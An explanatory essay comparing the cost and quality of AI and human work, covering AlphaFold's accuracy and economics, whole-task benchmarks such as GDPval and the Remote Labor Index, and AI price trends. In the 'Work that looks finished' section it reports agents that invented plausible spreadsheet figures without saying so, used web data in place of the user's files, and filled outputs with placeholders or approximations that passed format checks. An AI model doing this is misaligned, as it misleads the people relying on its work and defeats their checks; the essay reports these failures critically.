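AlphaFold 2 starts with only a protein's amino acid sequence. It searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and aligns their sequences. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, because a change in one often has to be balanced by a change in the other. The aligned sequences therefore contain clues about which parts of the chain are close together.

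A neural network trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank turns these clues into positions for the atoms. It can also use a known structure of a related protein as a template, but it does nearly as well without one, so AlphaFold can predict the structures of proteins that resemble nothing in the archive.

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted distances around it will match an experiment. Scores above 90 mean very high confidence, and scores below 70 mean low confidence. A low score can mean that AlphaFold has failed or that this part of the protein has no fixed shape.

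In July 2021 DeepMind released the AlphaFold 2 code and a free database of about 365,000 predictions, including almost all human proteins. It added about 560,000 more that December and expanded the database to over 200 million in July 2022. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a group including DeepMind and Nvidia has since added almost two million predictions of protein complexes (several proteins joined together). *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) describes an atlas from another system, ESMFold2, that covers far more proteins than AlphaFold's.

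### Where the $100,000 comes from

Hill and Stein put the cost of solving one structure on the order of $100,000 or more. They cite a 2017 economic analysis from Rutgers University, which estimated that replicating the whole Protein Data Bank would cost $12 billion. Slides from 2016 by wwPDB, the international partnership that runs the archive, already gave the same total, based on an assumed average of $100,000 per structure. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page from the American partner, now puts the replacement cost above $20 billion. It still assumes $100,000 per structure, but the archive has grown to over 200,000 structures.

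The best-known estimate, $100,000 per structure, is a round number from the organisations that run the archive, which have a reason to show that its contents are valuable. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* cites a 2009 study for a more specific figure of about $70,000 per structure in projects that solved proteins on a production line. It also says that redoing the nearly 90,000 structures then in the archive might cost $1–10 billion, or about $11,000 to $111,000 each. The $100,000 estimate is therefore plausible as an order of magnitude, although a difficult protein could cost far more and an easy one much less.

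The computing cost of a prediction depends on the length of the protein and on how much hardware is used to search for related sequences, which NVIDIA's *How to Accelerate Protein Structure Prediction at Proteome-Scale* describes as a compute-intensive step separate from folding. Suppose, for illustration, that one prediction takes an hour on a graphics card that rents for 50 cents an hour. It would then be 200,000 times cheaper than a $100,000 experiment. If it took ten hours, it would still be 20,000 times cheaper. Biologists pay nothing for predictions of proteins already in the database.

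The ratio leaves out the cost of the experimental structures AlphaFold was trained on. Spreading the archive's $12 billion cost equally over the 200 million predictions would add about $60 to each and cut the advantage from 200,000-fold to about 1,650-fold. A biologist choosing between a prediction and an experiment today can ignore that $60, because funders paid for the old structures long ago and for other reasons. But it does count against the idea that AI could have predicted the structures without the experiments.

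Many predictions are also at least partly unusable. Only 36 percent of the amino acids in human proteins have a confidence score above 90, and 42 percent score below 70. Some of the low-scoring regions have no fixed shape that an experiment could have found either, so not all of them are failed predictions.

### Who AlphaFold competes with

The natural comparison for AlphaFold is with experiments, which its users would otherwise pay for. But players of an online game and research groups in a scientific contest have also tried to predict structures without experiments.

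Researchers at the University of Washington released the protein-folding game Foldit in 2008. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen, and the software gives more points for shapes that are physically more plausible. In 2011 Firas Khatib and colleagues reported that players had modeled a monkey-virus protein well enough to solve its crystal structure by molecular replacement, after other approaches had failed. Many of the players had no training in biochemistry. Foldit players are volunteers, so their predictions cost a laboratory almost nothing in fees, and AlphaFold is barely cheaper. AlphaFold's advantage is that it doesn't need a crowd of people to work on each protein, and no game could have supplied one for 200 million proteins.

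The research groups are a much stronger baseline. Since 1994 they have competed every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* gives the usual deadline for predictions as three weeks. Independent assessors compare each prediction with the experimental structure.

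The assessors' main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. They lay the prediction over the experimental structure, find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions, and average the four percentages. They had long treated a score of about 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. According to Hill and Stein, the winners' average scores rarely passed 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018.

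*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that in 2020 AlphaFold 2 averaged 88 on 96 targets, with a typical error of about 1.5 Å along the protein's backbone. According to *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, it beat both the fully automatic programs and the entries produced with help from human experts. Those experts had their own software and weeks to work, so this was a fair contest against the best people in the field, and AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin. It was also cheaper. If an expert spent three working days on one protein at $50 an hour, the prediction would cost $1,200, or 2,400 times the illustrative 50 cents for AlphaFold 2.

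Comparing AlphaFold with people largely stopped making sense after 2020, because people started using AlphaFold. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* counted 110 research groups from 22 countries in the 2024 round, CASP16. Most groups that predicted complexes built on AlphaFold-Multimer or AlphaFold 3, two newer versions, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the groups collectively got every overall fold right, and Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, saw barely any room for improvement in the backbone. Complexes were much harder to predict. More than 30 percent of them were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to their antigens, and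 each group got only about a quarter of the challenging ones right.

The 2026 round of CASP drew 195 expert groups and 74 automatic servers. *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (CASP, 2026) says that the 2024 results suggested a plateau and that the new round focuses on problems AI had not solved. The first results came out at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of their candidate structures. The report's information comes from the winning side and gives rankings without scores, so it is too early to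 tell whether the plateau has ended.

### Confident predictions that are wrong

CASP uses the experimental structure as the answer key, so a program can at best match it. Some researchers suggested that AlphaFold might be more accurate than the published structures, because parts of those structures are guesswork where the data are unclear. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023). They computed 102 electron density maps from X-ray data without using the published structures, then checked whether AlphaFold's predictions or the published structures fitted the maps better.

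The published structures fitted the map much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. Stretching and bending each prediction to remove its overall distortion raised the predictions' average only to 0.67.

Two experimental structures of the same protein can differ because proteins flex and crystals squeeze them in different ways, so AlphaFold's errors are hard to interpret without knowing how large that difference is. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore also compared 926 pairs of experimental structures, each pair showing the same protein in two different crystal forms. The table gives the distances between matching points on the backbone, one for each amino acid.

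| What was compared with a published structure | Median difference | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, confidence above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| AlphaFold, confidence 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| AlphaFold, confidence 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| AlphaFold, confidence below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| A second experiment on the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence score is useful, since the errors grow steadily as it falls. But even where AlphaFold was most confident, its typical error was twice the difference between two experimental structures of the same protein, and one amino acid in ten was more than 2 Å out of place.

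The results were similar for side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone and often make the contact with a drug. Among amino acids that scored at least 70, 20 percent of side chains pointed in a noticeably different direction from the published structure, and 7 percent were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. For pairs of experiments, the figures were 6 and 2 percent. Of 733 amino acids that the original research papers had singled out by name, 7 percent were clearly incompatible, the same share as overall.

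If anything, these numbers probably make AlphaFold look too good, at least for human proteins, because 86 percent of the amino acids in the study scored above 90. Several members of the team work at Berkeley Lab, which notes that the researchers have long experience building models from experimental data. They also develop software for doing so, which gives them a stake in experiments, but their test used the raw data and they published it in full.

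An error of 1 Å matters little when comparing distantly related proteins, which often differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it does matter when fitting a drug into a pocket. If ten amino acids lined the pocket and each independently had a 10 percent chance of being badly misplaced, about two thirds of such pockets would contain at least one misplaced amino acid. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so fewer pockets are affected, but those pockets contain more errors.

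The review a prediction needs also depends on its use. The confidence score is a free and fairly good check for a biologist who wants only the overall fold, but if the biologist needs the position of every atom in a binding pocket, the only sufficient check may be the experiment. Review then costs as much as the experiment the AI was meant to replace, so by the formula for accepted outputs, replacing the experiment with the prediction can't save money, even if the prediction is free.

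### What predictions still miss

Many proteins change shape as they work, and an experiment can capture the shape a protein takes when bound to a particular drug or in a particular chemical environment. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one default shape and ignores bound molecules, so biologists can't rely on it to show what a protein looks like with a new drug attached.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can model proteins together with drug-like molecules, DNA and RNA. It narrowed the gap between prediction and experiment but did not close it. CASP's organisers wrote that in 2024 predictions of small molecules bound to proteins often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where the archive held few similar examples. They called immune complexes a major failure area. For RNA and DNA, AI methods were usually no better than older ones, and both failed badly on structures unlike any already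 known. Predicting the full range of shapes a protein takes is so difficult that the organisers made it a major area of expansion for the contest.

Drug companies have had some success with bound molecules by supplying more data. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, relaying a report in *Nature*, describes a consortium that trained OpenFold3, an open alternative to AlphaFold 3, on more than 20,000 of the companies' private structures. The resulting model was markedly more accurate than models trained on public data alone. At $100,000 each, those structures would have cost over $2 billion. The true cost of the experiments behind the improvement was probably much lower, because a laboratory can reuse most of the set-up when it solves one protein with many different molecules.

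AlphaFold also handles mutations poorly. When one amino acid changes, the related sequences that AlphaFold relies on stay nearly the same, so the predicted shape often barely changes, even if the real protein would unfold. DeepMind's AlphaMissense, released in 2023, estimates how likely such a change is to cause disease but does not predict the altered protein's structure.

### Did biologists stop doing experiments?

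Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures that researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024. The number of new structures did not fall after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, and neither did the number that appeared in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. Researchers were not just finishing old projects, since over 60 percent of deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release. If predictions could replace experiments, a price 200,000 times lower should have led researchers to do far fewer experiments.

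Biologists did not move much towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins they chose fell by only about one point. A study by Qian, which Hill and Stein cite, did find a shift away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes, so the aggregate figures may miss some substitution.

Experimental work also changed, because molecular replacement needs a similar structure to start from and a predicted one often works. Among crystal structures with no similar protein in the archive, the share solved by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By the end of the period, more than half of the structures solved by molecular replacement without a close experimental relative started from an AlphaFold model. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which this worked after every starting model from the archive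 had failed.

Studies of individual users support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that using AlphaFold 2 was associated with more experimental output and more novel structures. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* reports that users deposited 45 to 49 percent more structures than matched researchers who did not use it. Some of that difference is probably selection, because highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. An effect that large should also have been visible in the total number of structures, unless there were few users or other researchers deposited less. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) examines the whole field instead, and finds that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2.

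Continued spending on experiments does not prove that they are worth the money. Structural biologists spend mostly other people's money, and many have tenure and skills suited only to this work, so they may keep doing experiments longer than they should. But journals and other scientists still want the experimental results. In the editorial *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, the crystallographers Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) accept that AlphaFold has transformed their field and argue that the field still needs experiments.

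Predictions have made the biggest difference to people who would never have paid for a structure. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins without an earlier structure grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins that had one. In one case, the biochemist Andrea Pauli's group was studying how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a little-known sperm protein helped the group propose that three proteins work together in this process, and laboratory experiments then confirmed it. Early drug research showed no similar increase, though the data omit much private company research.

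### What AlphaFold surpassed

By November 2020, more than two years before GPT-4, AI had surpassed the best human experts at predicting the shape of a single protein without an experiment. It later did this at a cost per structure that no expert could match. This is one of the clearest cases of a machine overtaking people at a difficult scientific task, but it is only one task in a narrow field. Experiments remain more accurate, and AlphaFold's successors are still trained on their results.

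## Whole tasks: cost per completed job

Most paid work has no answer key, unlike a predicted protein structure, which a laboratory can check against a measurement. Whether the work is good enough depends on what the customer wanted it for, so a completed job, such as a legal memo or a set of floor plans, is a better unit for comparing costs than a token or an image. A job comes with a request that a reviewer can check the result against. Nobody can say what 1,000 words are worth without knowing what they are for, but somebody has usually charged a price for the same job or a very similar one.

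Several groups of researchers have given whole jobs to AI systems and recorded the quality and the cost. An attempt by an AI usually costs a tiny fraction of what a person charges. The saving on the finished job is much smaller and depends on what share of the attempts a customer would accept.

### From a cheap draft to a finished job

OpenAI's *GDPval* covers 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and each requires a product that a client or colleague would use, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with the human professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because the models had recognisable habits, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two experts who judged the same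 pair agreed only 71 percent of the time.

The human version of a task took 404 minutes on average and cost $361 at the median wage for the occupation. GPT-5 produced a draft in 1/90 of the time and at 1/474 of the cost. An expert's review of an AI draft took 109 minutes and cost $86.

The threshold from "What a fair cost comparison has to count" shows how much of that advantage is left in the finished job. Using the AI saves money only if C + R < pH, that is, if an attempt and its review cost less than the human work they save on average. The table applies this threshold to the four OpenAI models in the cost analysis, again using the model's win rate against the professionals for p and $361 for H.

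| Model | Draft (C) | Draft and review (C + R) | Win rate (p) | Human work saved (pH) | Net saving per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.07 | $86.07 | 12.5% | $45 | −$41 |
| o4-mini | $0.29 | $86.29 | 29.1% | $105 | $19 |
| o3 | $0.75 | $86.75 | 35.2% | $127 | $40 |
| GPT-5 | $0.76 | $86.76 | 39.0% | $141 | $54 |

GPT-4o produced the cheapest drafts, but it is the only model that loses money. Its draft cost 5,172 times less than the professional's work, but its work won only one comparison in eight, so using it would have added $41 to the cost of each task. GPT-5 cut the average cost of a finished job from $361 to $307, making it 1.18 times cheaper. With unlimited retries the figure rises to 1.63, but only if a task that GPT-5 has just failed is no harder than any other.

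This analysis slightly understates the models' advantage because it leaves out the cost of reviewing the human's work. If a supervisor would also spend $86 checking that work, GPT-5's advantage rises from 1.18 to 1.24.

Newer models do much better. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round of results, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons, and the top model in later results won or tied about 74 percent. At that rate, even a free model would only halve the cost of the finished job, because review would still cost $86 and redoing the other 26 percent of tasks would add $94 on average. The price of the draft matters little. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per task at its highest setting on coding tests. If a GDPval draft cost that much, the break-even win rate would rise only from 24 percent to 26 percent.

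### How good is good enough?

Beating an experienced professional is a stricter test than most customers would apply, so OpenAI asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version. They rated nearly half of it usable but worse than the professional's work, about 29 percent "bad" or "catastrophic", and 23 percent better than the human version after all.

A firm that took everything usable would accept about 82 percent of outputs instead of 39 percent. Its average cost would fall to about $151, and the professional's cost is 2.4 times that. But on about three tasks in ten, the firm would be accepting work that experts judged worse than a person's, so the larger saving comes partly from giving up quality.

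Catastrophic work made up about 3 percent of the losses, or roughly one task in 55. OpenAI defined the category as work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as an insult to a customer, a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GDPval's cost figures leave out the damage such mistakes can do. If a reviewer missed one catastrophic draft in ten and each miss cost the firm $30,000, the damage would cancel GPT-5's saving of $54 per task.

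*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measured usability directly. It drew more than 6,000 text tasks from the US Labor Department's database of job duties and collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. Thompson, one of the researchers, reports that the most capable models produced work that was usable without changes about two thirds of the time.

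This is the best available estimate of an acceptance rate for ordinary text work, because it covers so many tasks and the evaluators knew the jobs. At a two-thirds acceptance rate, the AI saves money if an attempt and its review together cost less than two thirds of what a person charges. If review costs 24 percent as much as the work, as in GDPval, the average cost of a task falls to 57 percent of the human price. But the researchers chose tasks that a language model could address in text, so the estimate doesn't apply to all work. An output can also be usable without being as good as a person's, so even with a two-thirds score, people could still do better on every task.

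### Projects that freelancers had already sold

Freelance projects are a harder test, and they come with real prices. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 of them, mostly by paying experienced freelancers on Upwork for samples of past work. The projects include 3D animations, architectural plans, computer games, advertisements and data analyses. The average project had taken a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

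The AI gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators agreed 94 percent of the time, probably because most failures were easy to see.

In the first results, from October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5 percent, or six projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7 percent. The evaluators found that 46 percent of the AI work was of poor quality, 36 percent was incomplete and 18 percent had corrupted files, with some work in more than one category. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. In other cases, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next, an inconsistency that image generators also show. The successes were mostly in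 audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and simple interactive charts.

GPT-5 beat professionals on 39 percent of GDPval's tasks around the same time. The two results are compatible because the tests use different work. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours and comes with detailed instructions on what to produce. A freelance project takes about four times as long on average and often requires the AI to make something visual and check how it looks. Quoting only one of these numbers can make the same model seem close to a professional or nearly useless.

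Scores have risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists Claude Fable 5 at 16.1 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. The previous leader had reached 4.17 percent. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) dates the new top score to July 2026, nine months after the first results. Some of the gain may come from better agent scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), which the newer models used, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

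An agent with an acceptance rate this low can still save money if review is quick. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes per project on average. At $22 an hour, roughly what the freelancers earned, reviewing all 240 of Manus's attempts would cost about $1,000. The projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720, so using Manus would save money if each attempt cost less than about $3.

That result may not hold for a real client, who would not have the freelancer's finished work to compare against, as the evaluators did. If a client needed an hour per project, review would cost $5,280, three times what Manus's successes were worth. Fable 5 could cover that review much more easily. If its successes were worth as much as the average project, an hour's review of each attempt would leave about $75 per attempt for computing. Manus's successes were worth only about half the average, and if the same is true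 of Fable 5, about $24 would be left.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the amount by which AI lowers the cost of buying all 240 projects. For each project, they use the freelancer's price or the cost of a successful AI attempt, whichever is lower. This understates what a client would pay because it leaves out the cost of review and failed attempts. A client who doesn't know in advance which six projects Manus can do has to pay for 240 attempts.

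The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, expect progress on the index and GDPval to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not imply AI can take over whole digital professions.

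### Work that looks finished

Review costs more when bad work looks good. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI agents on 16 computer tasks, including checking attendance records, modelling stock prices and designing a company's web page. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and ran four agents on the same tasks. A program checked each result at several stages.

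The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The researchers estimated that two of the agents cost an average of $0.94 and $2.39 per task, which is 96.2 and 90.4 percent less. On tasks that both sides completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 percent less time. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers', and the agents' average costs include the tasks they failed.

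Some failures were hard to notice. One task was to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, which is easy for a person. An agent that could not read the pictures made up plausible numbers and delivered a tidy spreadsheet without saying that it had done so. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from the company reports the user supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead.

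The study leaves out the cost of reviewing the agents' work. If checking a task costs 24 percent as much as doing it, as in GDPval, review adds about $5.90, which is more than either agent cost. The more expensive agent would then save money only if the client accepted more than about a third of its work. The invented bills are a worse problem. The only way to catch them is to read the bills again, which is most of the original job, so hardly any saving would be left.

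The human side of the study also included AI, since about a quarter of the freelancers' recorded sessions involved AI tools. Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those who used none, while those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7 percent slower, largely because they had to check and debug its output. The freelancers chose how to use AI, though, and the researchers suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over everything. In one example of dividing the work, a person found the right files for a data analysis that an agent had failed, and the agent then finished it correctly 68.7 percent faster than a person working alone.

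Newer models have the same problem with disguised failures. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on building-engineering projects. In one project, the agents had to download weather data, but some had no network connection. In nine attempts, agents filled the files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks and earned 50 points out of 100. In eight attempts at another project, agents replaced a required simulation with an approximation and delivered files that looked valid. The researchers worry that people will check less carefully as models improve, which would make such failures more expensive.

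### Writing the request

The building-engineering test covers only eight projects, including forecasting how many people would be in a building and modelling a heat pump. Engineers had already completed the projects and reported spending between 8 and 160 hours on each. An agent took nine minutes on average and cost $0.58 per attempt. The agents averaged 78 points and the engineers 84. About 79 percent of the agents' attempts met every passing threshold, compared with 100 percent for the engineers.

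The engineers' record is perfect partly because Jiang and colleagues accepted a project only if the engineer's own result passed. Agents still matched or beat the engineer's score on three projects, though the engineer had scored only 27 on one of these and 56 on another. On the third, in eleven attempts, agents noticed that the heat pump behaved differently in cold weather, which the engineer's method did not account for, and they scored higher than the engineer.

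The agents got these results from requests that took a lot of work to write. Each engineer first described the project as if assigning it to a colleague. An AI reviewer then asked questions until the request specified details such as the data, the files to deliver and the scoring. This took a median of 16 rounds of questions and 65 minutes of the engineer's time. On the seven projects that had both versions, the agents passed 5 percent of the time with the first description and 76 percent with the final request. In most of the failures with the first description, the agent had done reasonable engineering but delivered it in a form the scoring program could not check, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones.

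Suppose an engineer earns $60 an hour and the job takes eight hours, so the engineer costs $480. Writing the request costs $65, the agent costs 58 cents, and an hour's review costs $60. Redoing the 21 percent of jobs that fail adds about $101 on average. The total is about $226, which is 2.1 times cheaper than the engineer, although the agent's attempt alone is over 800 times cheaper. With the first description and a 5 percent success rate, the total would be about $517, so hiring the engineer would be cheaper.

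A client also has to explain the job to an engineer, and counting that work would make the comparison more favorable to the agent. But an engineer can ask about a missing detail partway through the job, while the agents in this test worked without human help after they started. GDPval found that GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, because the model struggled to work out the missing context.

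Expert advice was less useful than a clear request. When the engineers added tips on how to do the work, the success rate fell from 79 to 68 percent, apparently because some agents followed the suggested method even when a better one was available.

### Puzzles that people solved more cheaply

An AI's attempt can also cost more than a person's. The best-known example comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy, but language models did badly on them for years.

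In December 2024 François Chollet, who created the puzzles, published the results of testing OpenAI's o3 model on them. At its cheaper setting, o3 solved about 76 percent of the puzzles at about $20 each. Chollet wrote that paying a person to solve one cost about $5. An expensive setting used 172 times as much computing and solved about 88 percent. At the same price for computing, that setting would cost about $3,400 per puzzle, or about $29,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

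OpenAI had not released the model, so these costs were estimates. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later raised them. By the end of 2025, humans had lost their advantage because other models had matched o3's cheaper result for about a dollar per puzzle or less.

The o3 result shows that AI output is not always nearly free. A model that reasons at length or tries many answers can use enough computing to cost more than a person, even when the answer is only a small grid. For a few months, the AI was good at a task that people did more cheaply, the reverse of what the cost claim describes.

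ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, places players in interactive environments that they have to work out without instructions, and compares people and models by how many actions they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands how an environment works, it generally finishes within the range of human efficiency. Action counts are a good measure of how quickly a system learns, but they can't show which side is cheaper, because an action by a model and an action by a person cost different amounts.

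### What the models of 2023 could do

Most of these tests began in 2025 or later and did not include models from 2023. The oldest model in GDPval's cost analysis is GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which won 12.5 percent of its comparisons. GPT-4 was older and generally weaker, so it would probably have done no better, and it would have cost firms money on these tasks. On the freelance projects, the best agents of October 2025 completed almost nothing, so it is very unlikely that a 2023 model could have done more. Chollet reported ARC scores of 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024, which also suggests that a 2023 model would have done poorly.

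*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026), a test of office work, does include 2023 models. It ran 24 models on 690 tasks in a simulated workplace with an inbox, a calendar, customer records, website statistics and a project board. A typical task is to check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a meeting at the earliest free time. A program compares the final state of the workplace with the correct one, so the agent can take any steps that lead there.

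| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a harmful action | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 31.3% | 38.7% | $0.016 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 61.3% | 22.3% | $0.307 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 |

A harmful action is a mistake such as sending an email to the wrong person. GPT-3.5 Turbo took harmful actions more often than it completed tasks. GPT-4 completed 43 percent of the tasks in the original 2024 test and did something harmful in 26 percent. The 43 percent score was a bit too low because some of the original questions and answers contained mistakes. When Styles and Miller scored GPT-4 again on both versions, it got 49 percent on the old one and 57 percent on the corrected one.

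The tasks and their answers have been public since 2024, so newer models, unlike the 2023 models, may have seen them in training. Styles and Miller therefore treat the improvement as an upper bound on real progress. They also note that a real inbox is much messier than the simulated one.

The test has no human baseline, but an invented one shows how errors affect the cost. Suppose an office assistant could do each task for $1, fixing a harmful action costs $10, and someone notices every failure at no cost and has the assistant redo the task. The average cost per task would be $4.57 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, $2.92 with GPT-4 Turbo and $0.57 with Fable 5. Only Fable 5 would cost less than the assistant, even though its attempts were more expensive than those of the two 2023 models, which cost 2 and 31 cents.

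Scores on this test rose steadily over the three years. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that AI improved gradually and broadly across their text tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If that is how AI improves, different jobs become cheaper to hand over to AI at different times, depending on how much review they need and how much a mistake costs. In the office example, if a harmful action cost $1 to fix instead of $10, GPT-4 Turbo would already have been slightly cheaper than the assistant, at about 92 cents a task.

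## Is AI getting cheaper relative to people?

Wages change slowly, so any rapid change in the cost of AI relative to people must come from the price of AI. The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen sharply since 2022. The price of the best work AI can do at any given time has not fallen with it, and by some measures has risen.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

The usual way to measure the price of AI is to pick a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at successive dates. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. In November 2022, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20. By October 2024, a small Google model beat GPT-3.5's score on a general-knowledge test for 7 cents, about 286 times less. Stanford HAI reports the same fall as 280-fold. OpenAI itself made the first tenfold cut in little more than three months, by releasing a cheaper version of GPT-3.5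 in March 2023. At launch, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for each output token. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher than GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions for 12 cents.

Across all the benchmarks and scores that Epoch AI tracked, prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines began after January 2024. Some of these trends are based on as few as four models, and developers may have tuned small models to the tests, so a cheap model with GPT-4's score isn't necessarily as useful as GPT-4. Epoch AI also left out reasoning models because they use many more tokens, so comparing prices per token would make them look cheaper than they are.

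*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT FutureTech, priced whole benchmark runs, including the reasoning tokens. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year for the best deals on the market, and almost half as fast across all models. The coding result is the least certain because it is based on 19 models.

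Statistics offices usually measure inflation by following the price of the same product from month to month. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) shows that this method misses most of the fall in AI prices, because companies rarely cut an existing model's price by much and instead release a better model at a similar price. By this method, AI prices fell only about 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu then estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores and calculated how the price of a given level of ability changed across all the models on sale. That price fell about 40 percent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when new models arrived, and there was no clear fall from January to July 2026.

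These estimates depend heavily on which benchmarks are included. Six of them showed signs that newer models had seen the questions in training. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the measured gain in ability shrank by about half under two of the three statistical methods. The estimates also use list prices, so they would miss growing discounts for large customers.

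Du (2026) tracked prices by model class in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and found that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. The table converts all four results to the same unit.

| Study | What it follows | How many times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token of the cheapest model with a given score | 9 to 900 (median 50) |
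| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test run at a given score, best deals only | 5 to 10 |
| Du | Price per token within a class of model | 1.9 (economy), 1.6 (mid-tier) |
| Zhu | Price per token across all models, adjusted for ability | 1.7 |

The studies cover different years, so part of the spread may reflect a real slowdown, but most of it probably comes from differences in what they track. Prices fall at roughly the 5-fold to 10-fold rate for a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months, but hardly at all for a buyer who stays with one model.

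None of these figures is the price of a finished job. Zhu tried to measure that too and could not establish a decline, but the data were thin. Zhu used a single count of tokens per task, taken in the summer of 2026, for every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimated that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in their study, too few to test that estimate.

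### The price of the best available work

OpenAI's current top model costs only a third less per output token than GPT-4 did at its launch more than three years ago, and it writes far more tokens on a hard problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer.

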